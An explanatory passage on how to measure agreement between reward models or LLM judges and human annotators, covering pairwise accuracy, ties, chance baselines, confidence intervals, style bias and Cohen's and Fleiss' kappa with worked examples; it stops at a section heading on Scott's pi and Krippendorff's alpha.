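# Measuring agreement between reward models and human rankers: accuracy, chance baselines and kappa

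## What does it mean for a reward model to agree with human rankers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses and use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. To check whether the scores are reliable, developers compare them with human judgements on responses outside the training data. An annotator says which of two responses is better, and the developers count how often the reward model gives that response the higher score. The resulting percentage, called pairwise accuracy, depends on the model but also on whose judgement serves as the standard, how ties are treated and how results are averaged. Any of these choices can change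 it by ten percentage points or more.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model and give the copy a final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). They then train the copy on triples of a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected.

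The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. The training loss for one comparison is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

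The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no probability, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, since any transformation that keeps the order also keeps the same best response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds that if people only ever supply comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward for the scores to match. Researchers therefore usually measure agreement on order alone. But a reward model that misorders nearly equal responses can then have the same accuracy as one that misorders responses of very different quality. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close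 in quality.

### Why people want a stand-in for annotators

Human judgement is slow and expensive, and RLHF needs a great deal of it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors' rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. The reward model trained on those rankings then provided the training signal for reinforcement learning by scoring the language model's responses to another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

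A reward model can also act as a selector. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores for a coarser selection, choosing which saved version of a model to keep. Finally, a reward model can act as an evaluator, replacing a panel of people in deciding whether one AI system is better than another.

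A general language model can also serve as an evaluator. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied these LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. An LLM judge receives a question, two answers and an instruction to say which answer is better or to call a tie. It may never have been trained on the kind of human preference labels used to train reward models. The same agreement statistics apply to both, but reward models produce scores while LLM judges produce verdicts.

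### From a ranking to pairwise accuracy

Annotators often rank several responses at once, because a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A > B > C > D, and a reward model scores them 2.1, 0.4, 1.3 and −0.6. The model therefore ranks them A > C > B > D.

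| Pair | Annotator's choice | Reward scores | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 2.1 and 0.4 | yes |
| A, C | A | 2.1 and 1.3 | yes |
| A, D | A | 2.1 and −0.6 | yes |
| B, C | B | 0.4 and 1.3 | no |
| B, D | B | 0.4 and −0.6 | yes |
| C, D | C | 1.3 and −0.6 | yes |

Five of six pairs match, so pairwise accuracy is 83%.

Many studies instead report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). It is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. In this example, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, because if C of N pairs match, then N − C are reversed, and tau = (C − (N − C))/N = 2C/N − 1. A tau of 0.67 is therefore the same result as an accuracy of 83%, though it can look weaker.

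The same data can be scored with stricter measures. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, adds best-of-N accuracy, which counts a prompt as correct only if the preferred response outscores every alternative. The model above passes because it ranks A first, but it fails on exact match, which requires every pair to be ranked correctly.

Pairwise accuracy, the lenient measure, can be much higher than exact match, the strict one. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chinese benchmark with five responses per prompt. On its open-source prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reached a pairwise accuracy of 75.4% and an exact match of 32.9%. The benchmark has about 6.8 untied pairs per prompt, so if errors were independent across pairs, exact match would be only about 15%. The errors are clearly not independent, because some prompts are harder than others, and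 a model that ranks A above B and B above C will also rank A above C. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking therefore provide much less information than 36 pairs from 36 prompts, and an error margin that treats them as equivalent will be too narrow.

### Whose judgement is the reference?

Measuring accuracy requires a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct. Preference data have no answer key to supply this label, as math problems do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

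The same reward model ranks the same four responses A > C > B > D. This example adds two annotators, and an expert who has found a factual error in A.

| Reference label | Ranking | Matching pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A > B > C > D | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Annotator 2 | A > C > B > D | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Annotator 3 | C > A > B > D | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Majority of the three | A > C > B > D | 6 of 6 | 100% |
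| Expert | B > A > C > D | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The same model's agreement score depends on which human judgments it is compared with. It agrees with individual annotators 89% of the time on average, and with their majority vote 100% of the time, because the vote discards dissenting judgments. It agrees with the expert 67% of the time.

Majority preferences can form a loop. If one annotator ranks A > B > C, another B > C > A and another C > A > B, then most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Wen and colleagues found conflicts like this when they combined rankings from several annotators, each of whom had compared three of the five responses. Their algorithm finds these loops, merges the responses in each loop into a tie, and sorts the result into a partial ranking. The reference label therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and the test leaves out the pairs on which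 annotators contradicted one another most directly.

At the other extreme, the reference label is a single person's vote. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Three of the judges, all low-cost models from different companies, gave a clear verdict on 2,351 of these comparisons. All three contradicted the voter on 15.8% of those; if their errors were independent, this would have happened on 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have picked the answer that most readers would call worse, in which case competent judges would all be marked wrong. One vote per comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Disagreement among people also limits the score any model can reach.

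### What to do with ties

Reward models generally produce finely graded scores and almost never give two responses the same one. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models for generated video. Two of them, PickScore and VideoReward, each produced about 15,000 distinct scores and rarely tied. One exception was LiFT, another of the nine, which produced ten distinct scores and tied on 61% of pairs.

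An evaluator then has to choose how to score ties. Suppose a coarser reward model gives A, B, C and D the marks 8, 7, 7 and 3, and Annotator 1's ranking is the reference. Five pairs match, none is reversed, and B and C tie. Accuracy is 83% if the tie counts as an error, 100% if it is dropped, and 92% if it earns half a point. Li and colleagues count ties as errors in their main results because, they argue, a tie fails to order responses that people can tell apart. They note that published benchmarks usually drop ties. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a language model to write out scores on a bounded scale, gives half credit, the expected result of breaking ties by coin toss. Its 32-billion-parameter version tied on 8.2% of pairs.

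How ties are counted can change the order of a leaderboard. Li and colleagues made test pairs by degrading a video in a known way, for instance by shuffling its segments, and labelled the original as the better one. Human raters agreed with that label on 347 of 360 pairs. VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, scored 58.0% and ranked seventh of nine when ties counted as errors, but scored 71.3% and ranked second when ties were dropped. The score with ties as errors is roughly the score without ties multiplied by the share of pairs on which the model did not tie, so a low score under the stricter rule may reflect bad ordering or just coarse scoring. LiFT, which scored 19.5% with ties as errors and 50.7% without them, had both problems.

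Annotators tie as well, and then a model that never ties has no way of matching them. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, worked through this problem for automatic measures of translation quality. They propose an accuracy that credits a tie whenever the human scores tie too:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The human scores tie on six of the 15 pairs. If those six are excluded, the second metric is right on all nine remaining pairs and the first on eight. Crediting correctly predicted ties reverses the ranking, with the first metric scoring 14/15, or 93%, and the second 9/15, or 60%. The simple relation between tau and accuracy also does not hold when there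 are ties, since the common versions of tau treat ties differently and none of them rewards a correctly predicted tie. Because the new accuracy can disadvantage metrics that rarely tie, Deutsch and colleagues pair it with a calibration step that introduces ties into finely graded scores.

LLM judges routinely produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that two metrics trained to output a continuous score tied on at most 1.3% of pairs, whereas GPT-4, prompted to grade translations, tied on 47% to 70%. Side-by-side comparisons can also produce ties. An LLM judge's verdict can flip when the answers swap places, so Zheng and colleagues asked twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Han and Kim followed the same procedure, and their judges tied on 11.6% to 22.1% of comparisons. Their sample contained only votes for one answer or the other, so a judge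 that tied on 22.1% of comparisons could have agreed with the voters on at most 77.9%.

One study can report two very different agreement rates depending on whether ties are counted. Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation Agreement on MT-bench First Turn* lists results from Zheng and colleagues for the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them, while two humans agreed on 63% and 81%. GPT-4's rate was therefore three or four points higher when ties were treated the same way, but comparing its 85% with the humans' 63% would suggest a gap of 22 points.

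### What the average runs over

Suppose a reward model orders 27 of 36 pairs correctly on a prompt with nine responses, and 6 of 6 on a prompt with four. Its accuracy is 33/42, or 79%, if we average over pairs, but 88% if we average the two prompts' accuracies of 75% and 100%. Averaging over pairs gives more weight to prompts with longer rankings because they contain more pairs.

The average also depends on how categories are weighted. *DualEval* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, reports how often a proprietary reward model picked the response that humans preferred, excluding ties. The rates were 73.9% on 195 coding pairs, 87.5% on 120 mathematics pairs, 71.5% on 200 miscellaneous pairs and 74.2% on 376 general pairs. The mean over all 891 pairs is 75.3%. The mean over the four categories is higher, at 76.8%, because mathematics, the smallest category and the one with the highest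 agreement, counts for a quarter of that mean.

A difference of 1.5 points is harmless, but the difference can be much larger on RewardBench, the benchmark of Lambert and colleagues. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and about 17,000 in a fifth section made up of older preference datasets. The final score is a weighted mean of the five section scores in which the older datasets count half as much as any other section, partly because their labels are noisy. Two neighbours in the published ranking, stablelm-2-12b-chat and reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct, have final scores of 77.4 and 76.9, but they score 48.4 and 74.3 on the older datasets. Weighting each section by its number of pairs would change their final scores to roughly 54 and 75.

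The published and pooled scores are both legitimate summaries. The published score gives more weight to deliberately constructed tests of code, refusals and trick questions, while the pooled score would mostly measure performance on ordinary preference data, especially summaries and helpful dialogue. A reader who wants to replace annotators on a particular kind of task should look at the score for the section closest to that task and ignore the total.

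### Single responses and whole systems

So far, this section has covered agreement on individual items, meaning which of two responses is better. Evaluators usually want to know which of two systems is better overall, and high agreement on individual responses does not guarantee high agreement on systems.

Suppose systems X and Y answer 100 prompts and people prefer X's answer on 60. One reward model agrees with people on 70 prompts and has the same 30% error rate on both systems' wins, reversing 18 of X's 60 and 12 of Y's 40. It gives X 54 wins, so X still ranks first. A second reward model agrees with people on 85 prompts, but all 15 of its errors are on prompts that X won, perhaps because X's answers are terse. It gives X 45 wins, so Y ranks first. If a model has the same error rate e on both systems' wins, a true win rate w becomes 0.5 + (w − 0.5)(1 − 2e). Even errors therefore shrink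 the gap between the systems without changing its direction, as long as e is below one half, while uneven errors can reverse it.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this with 63 systems, 500 prompts and 48 evaluators, eight of them reward models and the rest LLM judges under various prompts. They combined each evaluator's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The best LLM judge reached a tau of 0.83. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.82, meaning it put about 91% of system pairs in the human order. Evaluators that did better on the individual items in RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues acknowledge that some of this mismatch may arise because the LLM judges worked from slightly different prompts in the two tests and because some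 reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench.

Errors on single comparisons do not always cancel out when there are many of them. Han and Kim registered a version of the hypothesis that they would cancel out before collecting their judges' verdicts, and it failed. Agreement on single comparisons was low for all five LLM judges, with a median of 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On the ranking of nine systems, two judges put 34 of the 36 system pairs in the human order, two put 30, and GPT-6 Luna put 21. Luna's errors were systematic, as it favoured systems made by Anthropic much more strongly than human voters did. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of Luna's preferences but would not bring those preferences closer to the voters'.

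## What would a random ranking score?

Matching people on 60% of decisions is a modest result for a reward model that chooses between two responses and a strong one for a model that has to find the best of ten. The usual reference point for judging such a figure is a random ranker, which gives every response a random score, so all orders are equally likely. The chance baseline is the random ranker's average result under the scoring rule used for the model.

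### The baseline for each scoring rule

| Scoring rule | Chance baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order a pair correctly | 1/2 | 50% |
| Guess win, loss or tie with equal probability | 1/3 | 33% |
| Pick the best of k responses | 1/k | 25% for four responses |
| Reproduce a full ranking of k responses | 1/k! | 4.2% for four responses |
| Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho | 0 | 0 |
| Kendall's W among m rankers | 1/m | 0.5 for two rankers |

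A random ranker puts the preferred response on top with probability 1/k, because that response is equally likely to land in any of the k positions. With four responses, this is 1/4. Three independent coin tosses would give 1/8, but the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same score for the preferred response. If that score happens to be high, the response will probably beat all three others. A random ranker matches the annotator's full ranking with probability 1/k!, because k responses have k! = k × (k−1) × … × 1 possible orders and only one matches.

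Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two lists of rank positions. A random ranking scores zero on average on both tau and rho, because any order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing an order flips the sign of both statistics.

A single result can be far from these averages when there are few responses. Of the 24 possible orders of four responses, one matches the annotator's exactly and three reverse a single pair, so a random ranker has a one-in-six chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right.

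When ties are allowed, the baseline depends on how the guesser uses them. A uniform guess among win, loss and tie is right a third of the time, however often people tie. A guesser that never ties does better when people rarely tie. If they tie on 20% of pairs, it scores 40%. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by computing chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. For a reward model that ties on a share t of pairs and guesses on the rest, the baseline is (1 − t)/2 when ties count as errors. LiFT, the video reward model that tied on 61% of pairs, has a baseline of 19.5% by this formula, equal to its actual score.

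### Why Kendall's W is not zero under chance

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankers. To compute it for m rankers and n responses, add up the ranks that each response received, and let S be the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

The denominator scales W so that it equals 1 when all rankers agree. W is 0 only if every response receives the same rank total, which for two rankers means exactly opposite orders.

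If m rankers each rank n responses independently and at random, the expected W is 1/m, whatever the value of n. A response's rank in one random ranking has variance (n² − 1)/12, so its total across m rankings has variance m(n² − 1)/12. Summing over the n responses gives an expected S of mn(n² − 1)/12, and substituting this into the formula for W gives 1/m. The expected W is therefore 0.5 for two rankers, 0.33 for three and 0.1 for ten.

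The same W can therefore indicate very different levels of agreement, depending on the number of rankers, m. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankers is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.6 corresponds to an average rho of 0.56 among ten rankers but only 0.2 between two. A comparison of one reward model with one annotator has two rankers, and rho is easier to interpret in that case because its chance baseline is zero.

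### Baselines in published benchmarks

Each item in RewardBench is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, so Lambert and colleagues give 50% as the score for a random model. A reward model can have a high total score and still score near 50% in one section. Reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct scored 97.8% on the ordinary chat section but 50.7% on the 456 pairs of the hard chat section, which include trick questions and answers to subtly different prompts.

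Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) lowered the baseline to 25% in *REWARDBENCH 2* by giving most prompts one correct and three incorrect responses. They wanted to give reward models more room to improve and to keep scores clearly above chance even on hard subsets. For instance, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored only 37.2% on prompts with precise constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", which is still 12 points above chance.

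The 25% baseline doesn't apply to one of the six domains, where questions have several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". Part of the score in this domain depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. With seven correct and three incorrect answers, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of doing this.

Scores with different baselines are hard to compare directly. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.9% over the other five domains of RewardBench 2, where the baseline is 25%, and scored 70.1% on the pairs in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where the baseline is 50%. The first score is 64% of the way from its baseline to a perfect score, while the second is only 40% of the way. This rescaling, which has the same form as kappa, removes the effect of guessing but not differences in question difficulty.

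For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues give a random agreement rate of 33% when ties count and 50% when they don't. GPT-4's agreement rates on the opening questions, 66% and 85%, are therefore 49% and 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The higher baseline explains only part of the difference between the two agreement rates. Leaving out ties also cut the number of votes from 1,343 to 859, and the votes removed were probably on the closest comparisons.

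A lenient rule for ties can raise the baseline much further. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports how often two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, agreed about generated job interviews. On one of six comparisons, they agreed 30.5% of the time, or 86.5% if a tie from either judge counted as agreement. Over all comparisons, GPT-4o tied 32% of the time and Llama 17%. Two judges that tied at these rates and otherwise picked a winner at random would agree 34% of the time under the strict rule and 72% under the lenient one. The agreement on that comparison was therefore no better than chance under the strict rule and about 15 points above chance under the lenient one.

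### A model trained on random labels

If the 50% baseline is right, a model trained on meaningless preference labels should score 50%. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PaTaRM* on a pairwise generative reward model, a language model trained to read two responses and write which is better. They randomly flipped none, 20% or 50% of the training labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench. With half the labels flipped, a label carries no information about which response is better.

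| Labels flipped | Before this training | After 32 steps | After 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 49.9% |

Training on random labels destroyed an ability the model already had, and most of the decline came within 32 steps. Flipping 20% of the labels did no visible harm, presumably because four in five were still correct.

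A conventional reward model also fell to chance at 50% noise. Jian and colleagues' own method, PaTaRM, trains a language model to grade each response several times against written criteria. PaTaRM fell and then partly recovered. The recovery can't have come from the flipped labels. Jian and colleagues credit the averaging over gradings, which they think preserved ranking ability from an earlier stage of training.

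### What beating chance establishes

Suppose a reward model orders 61 of 100 pairs the same way annotators do. A random ranker would match the annotators on 50 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Its binomial probability of matching 61 or more, or 39 or fewer, is 3.5%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the reward model's accuracy is 51% to 70%.

So the scores are probably related to the annotators' preferences on pairs like these. But the interval is wide enough that the model could be nearly useless or fairly good, and the test doesn't show why it scores some answers higher than others. It might be giving higher scores to correct answers, or just to long ones.

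Statistical significance also depends on sample size. An accuracy of 51% on 17,000 independent pairs, about the number in RewardBench's older datasets, is 2.6 standard errors above chance and would easily pass the usual significance test. Yet someone who used that model to choose between two responses would get the preferred one 51 times in 100 instead of 50. A reward model that gets 13 of 20 pairs right may well be useful, but its result isn't significant, because a random ranker would score at least that far from 10, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

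The accuracy a model needs depends on what it is for and what the alternative costs. An evaluator should set that minimum before the test, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it.

### Pairs from the same prompt are not independent

The calculation for 61 of 100 assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranking are not. If a random ranker puts A above B, the probability that it also puts A above C is 2/3 rather than 1/2, because A is more likely to be near the top.

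When a random ranker orders K responses, the variance of the number of matching pairs is (2K + 5)/9 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. With nine responses, this factor is 2.6, so the match rate over the 36 pairs varies as much as it would over about 14 independent pairs. If the 100 pairs in the example came from ten rankings of five responses, the factor is 1.67. The standard deviation then rises from 5 pairs to 6.5, and the probability of a score at least as far from 50% as 61% rises from 3.5% to about 10%, so we can no longer rule out chance with much confidence.

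Benchmarks have this problem too. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how RM-Bench compares three versions of a correct response with three of an incorrect one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. Its 129 chat prompts therefore yield 1,161 comparisons. If these were independent, an accuracy of 53% would be 2.0 standard errors above chance. Accounting only for each response appearing in three comparisons reduces this to 1.3. The true figure is probably lower still, because the three versions have the same content, so a reward model that misses an error in one is likely to miss it in the others.

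Resampling by prompt accounts for all of these dependencies without a formula. With 200 prompts, an evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, keeps every pair from each drawn prompt, and computes the accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling individual pairs would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. To compare two reward models, the evaluator scores both on the same draws and records the difference in accuracy. Ten prompts would be too few for this method.

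Small differences in published results often look less certain once a confidence interval is calculated. On MT-Bench's opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with annotators was four points higher than the annotators' agreement with one another. The two rates are based on 859 and 479 votes. Even if all these votes were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 8 points. This interval is only a rough guide, because the votes come from 58 annotators judging answers to the same 80 questions.

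### Stronger comparators than chance

A random ranker is a weak baseline because nobody who needs preference labels would assign them at random. A rule that takes almost no effort to apply, such as always choosing the longer response, is a more realistic baseline.

*AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of how well language models follow instructions, includes this rule in its table of evaluators. Four annotators each judged the same set of about 650 pairs. The table lists how often each evaluator matched the majority of the annotators. For a single human, it lists how often one annotator matched the majority of the other three.

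| Evaluator | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| ChatGPT as LLM judge | 57.3% |
| Always choose the longer response | 62.2% |
| text_davinci_003, an older OpenAI model, as LLM judge | 64.1% |
| Single human annotator | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% |

The length rule's accuracy is 78% of the way from chance to that of a single human. ChatGPT's 57.3% is more than three standard errors above chance, but five points below the 62% achieved by counting characters. The reward model that got 61 of 100 pairs right could not have been distinguished from the length rule, because 62% is well inside its confidence interval.

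The annotators preferred longer responses, choosing the longer one 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. The AlpacaEval developers suspect a bias in the annotators and warn that crowdworkers often put style ahead of factual accuracy, though longer answers may often be better because they are more complete. When used to rank whole systems, the length rule had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. Neither figure is precise, because only nine systems were ranked.

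An evaluator can build a slightly stronger comparator by fitting a logistic regression to a few surface features, such as length, the number of list items and the presence of headings. An older reward model is another good choice, especially if the evaluator is deciding whether to pay for a new one. Every comparator should be tested on the same pairs as the new model, because the length rule's 62.2% on AlpacaEval's data is weak evidence of how it would do on medical answers or code.

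Only the pairs on which the reward model and the comparator disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose the comparator is a length rule, and the two disagree on 300 of 1,000 pairs from separate prompts, with the reward model right on 170 of these and the length rule on 130. The reward model is then four percentage points more accurate on the 1,000 pairs. If the two were equally accurate, the 300 disagreements would split 150 to 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so a split of 170 to 130 is 2.3 standard deviations from even.

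### When style is set against correctness

In AlpacaEval's data, style usually predicts human preference, so a reward model can do well by following style. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate style from correctness. They collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts, both usually from GPT-4o, and produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown such as headings and lists. They used human checks, code tests or known answers to determine which response was correct.

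The nine comparisons for each prompt fall into three groups. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy, the styles match in Normal, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard. A random ranker scores 50% on all three. A rule that always picks the longer response would score close to 100% on Easy and close to 0% on Hard, so on average it would do no better than random.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models in the 2024 RM-Bench test, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The Hard score is only 3.4 points below the 50% expected by chance. RM-Bench averages four domains equally, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, and the standard error of the Hard score would be about 1.6 points if all three Hard comparisons for a prompt always came out the same way. The 28-point drop from Normal to Hard is much better evidence of a style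 bias than the shortfall from chance.

A model that scores near 50% therefore isn't necessarily guessing. On the log-odds scale, where 50% is zero, this model's Normal score is 1.08. Favourable style adds 1.01 and unfavourable style subtracts 1.22. Style affected its choices about as much as correctness did, and on the Hard pairs the two roughly cancelled out.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect version raised its score to 4.66.

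Later models have done better. In Jian and colleagues' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaTaRM scored 74.7% on Hard. A conventional reward model built from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, and trained on the same data scored 56.2%. Qwen3-8B without this training, prompted as an LLM judge, scored 62.8%, so the conventional training may have strengthened the preference for style.

RM-Bench's labels record correctness, not preference, so a reward model can score low on Hard and still agree with people. If annotators favoured longer answers, length would predict the winner in the training data. A reward model could learn this pattern, match those annotators well on new pairs, and still choose the longer, wrong answer on RM-Bench.

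## How do Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance?

A random ranker matches an annotator on half of all pairs, but two raters who favour the same label can match by accident more often than that. If both pick the first-shown response on 80% of pairs, they will agree on 68% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. Kappa coefficients estimate this accidental agreement from the labels the raters gave. Most of them have the form

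kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is observed agreement and p_e is chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the formula as a ratio. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could have reached, and the numerator is how much they did reach. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse. The versions differ mainly in how they calculate p_e.

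### Cohen's kappa for a reward model and an annotator

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed his kappa coefficient in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. For pairwise preferences, the categories are "first" and "second", after the order in which the responses are shown. Suppose a reward model and an annotator judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Annotator picks first | Annotator picks second | Total |
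|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks first | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Reward model picks second | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so p_o is 0.75. The model picks first on 55% of pairs and the annotator on 60%. If their choices were independent, both would pick first on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of pairs and both would pick second on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and

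kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

The two raters' agreement was 24 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 49. If they could also call ties, the table would have a third row and column, and p_e would have a third term.

Kappa is lower than observed agreement unless agreement is perfect. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, derives the gap between them as p_e(1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e), which is 0.26 here. A kappa of 0.49 therefore means here that the model was right about 75% of the time, not about half.

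### The shortcut for balanced pairs

With two categories, the calculation often reduces to one line. Suppose the annotator prefers the first-shown response on half the pairs, and the model picks it on a share q. Then

p_e = q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever the value of q. Substituting 1/2 into the formula gives

kappa = (p_o − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2p_o − 1.

| Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|
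| 60% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 |

In this case kappa only rescales accuracy, so two reward models tested on the same pairs rank in the same order on either measure. Confidence intervals rescale in the same way, so the earlier example of 61 matches in 100, with an interval of 51% to 70%, becomes a kappa of 0.22 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.40. The same formula converts pairwise accuracy into Kendall's tau when there are no ties.

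The shortcut is still a good approximation when the labels are slightly unbalanced. If one rater picks the first item at a rate of 1/2 + x and the other at 1/2 + y, then p_e is 1/2 + 2xy. In the 100-pair example, x is 0.05 and y is 0.10, so p_e is 0.51. The shortcut gives a kappa of 0.50, and the exact formula gives 0.49.

Preference datasets often store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. If an evaluator always codes the chosen response as "first", the annotator's label never varies. A model that is right on 95% of pairs then picks "first" 95% of the time, so p_o and p_e are both 0.95 and Cohen's kappa is zero despite the model's high accuracy. Randomizing the order of the two responses in each pair before computing kappa avoids this.

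### Fleiss' kappa for three annotators

With more than two annotators, a pair of responses can have partial agreement. Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician, dealt with this in 1971 by counting, for each item, the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. If n annotators judge an item and n₁ of them choose first and n₂ second, the agreement on that item is

(n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)) / (n(n − 1)).

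Suppose three annotators judge five response pairs.

| Response pair | Votes for first | Votes for second | Agreement on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | mean 0.73 |

A two-to-one vote scores 1/3 because only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. The observed agreement is the mean score over the five items, 0.73.

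Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the pooled votes. Nine of the 15 votes are for first and six are for second, so the frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, and p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.733 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.44.

Fleiss' kappa uses only the vote counts, not who cast each vote, so it also works when a different trio of crowdworkers judges each pair, as long as every pair gets the same number of votes. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, so it requires a record of which rater gave each label.

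Fleiss' kappa among annotators measures how well they agree with one another. It doesn't involve the reward model, so a developer who reports it beside the model's accuracy is describing the quality of the labels. To measure the model's agreement with these annotators on the same scale, the developer could compute Cohen's kappa between the model and each of the three annotators and average the results.

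### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

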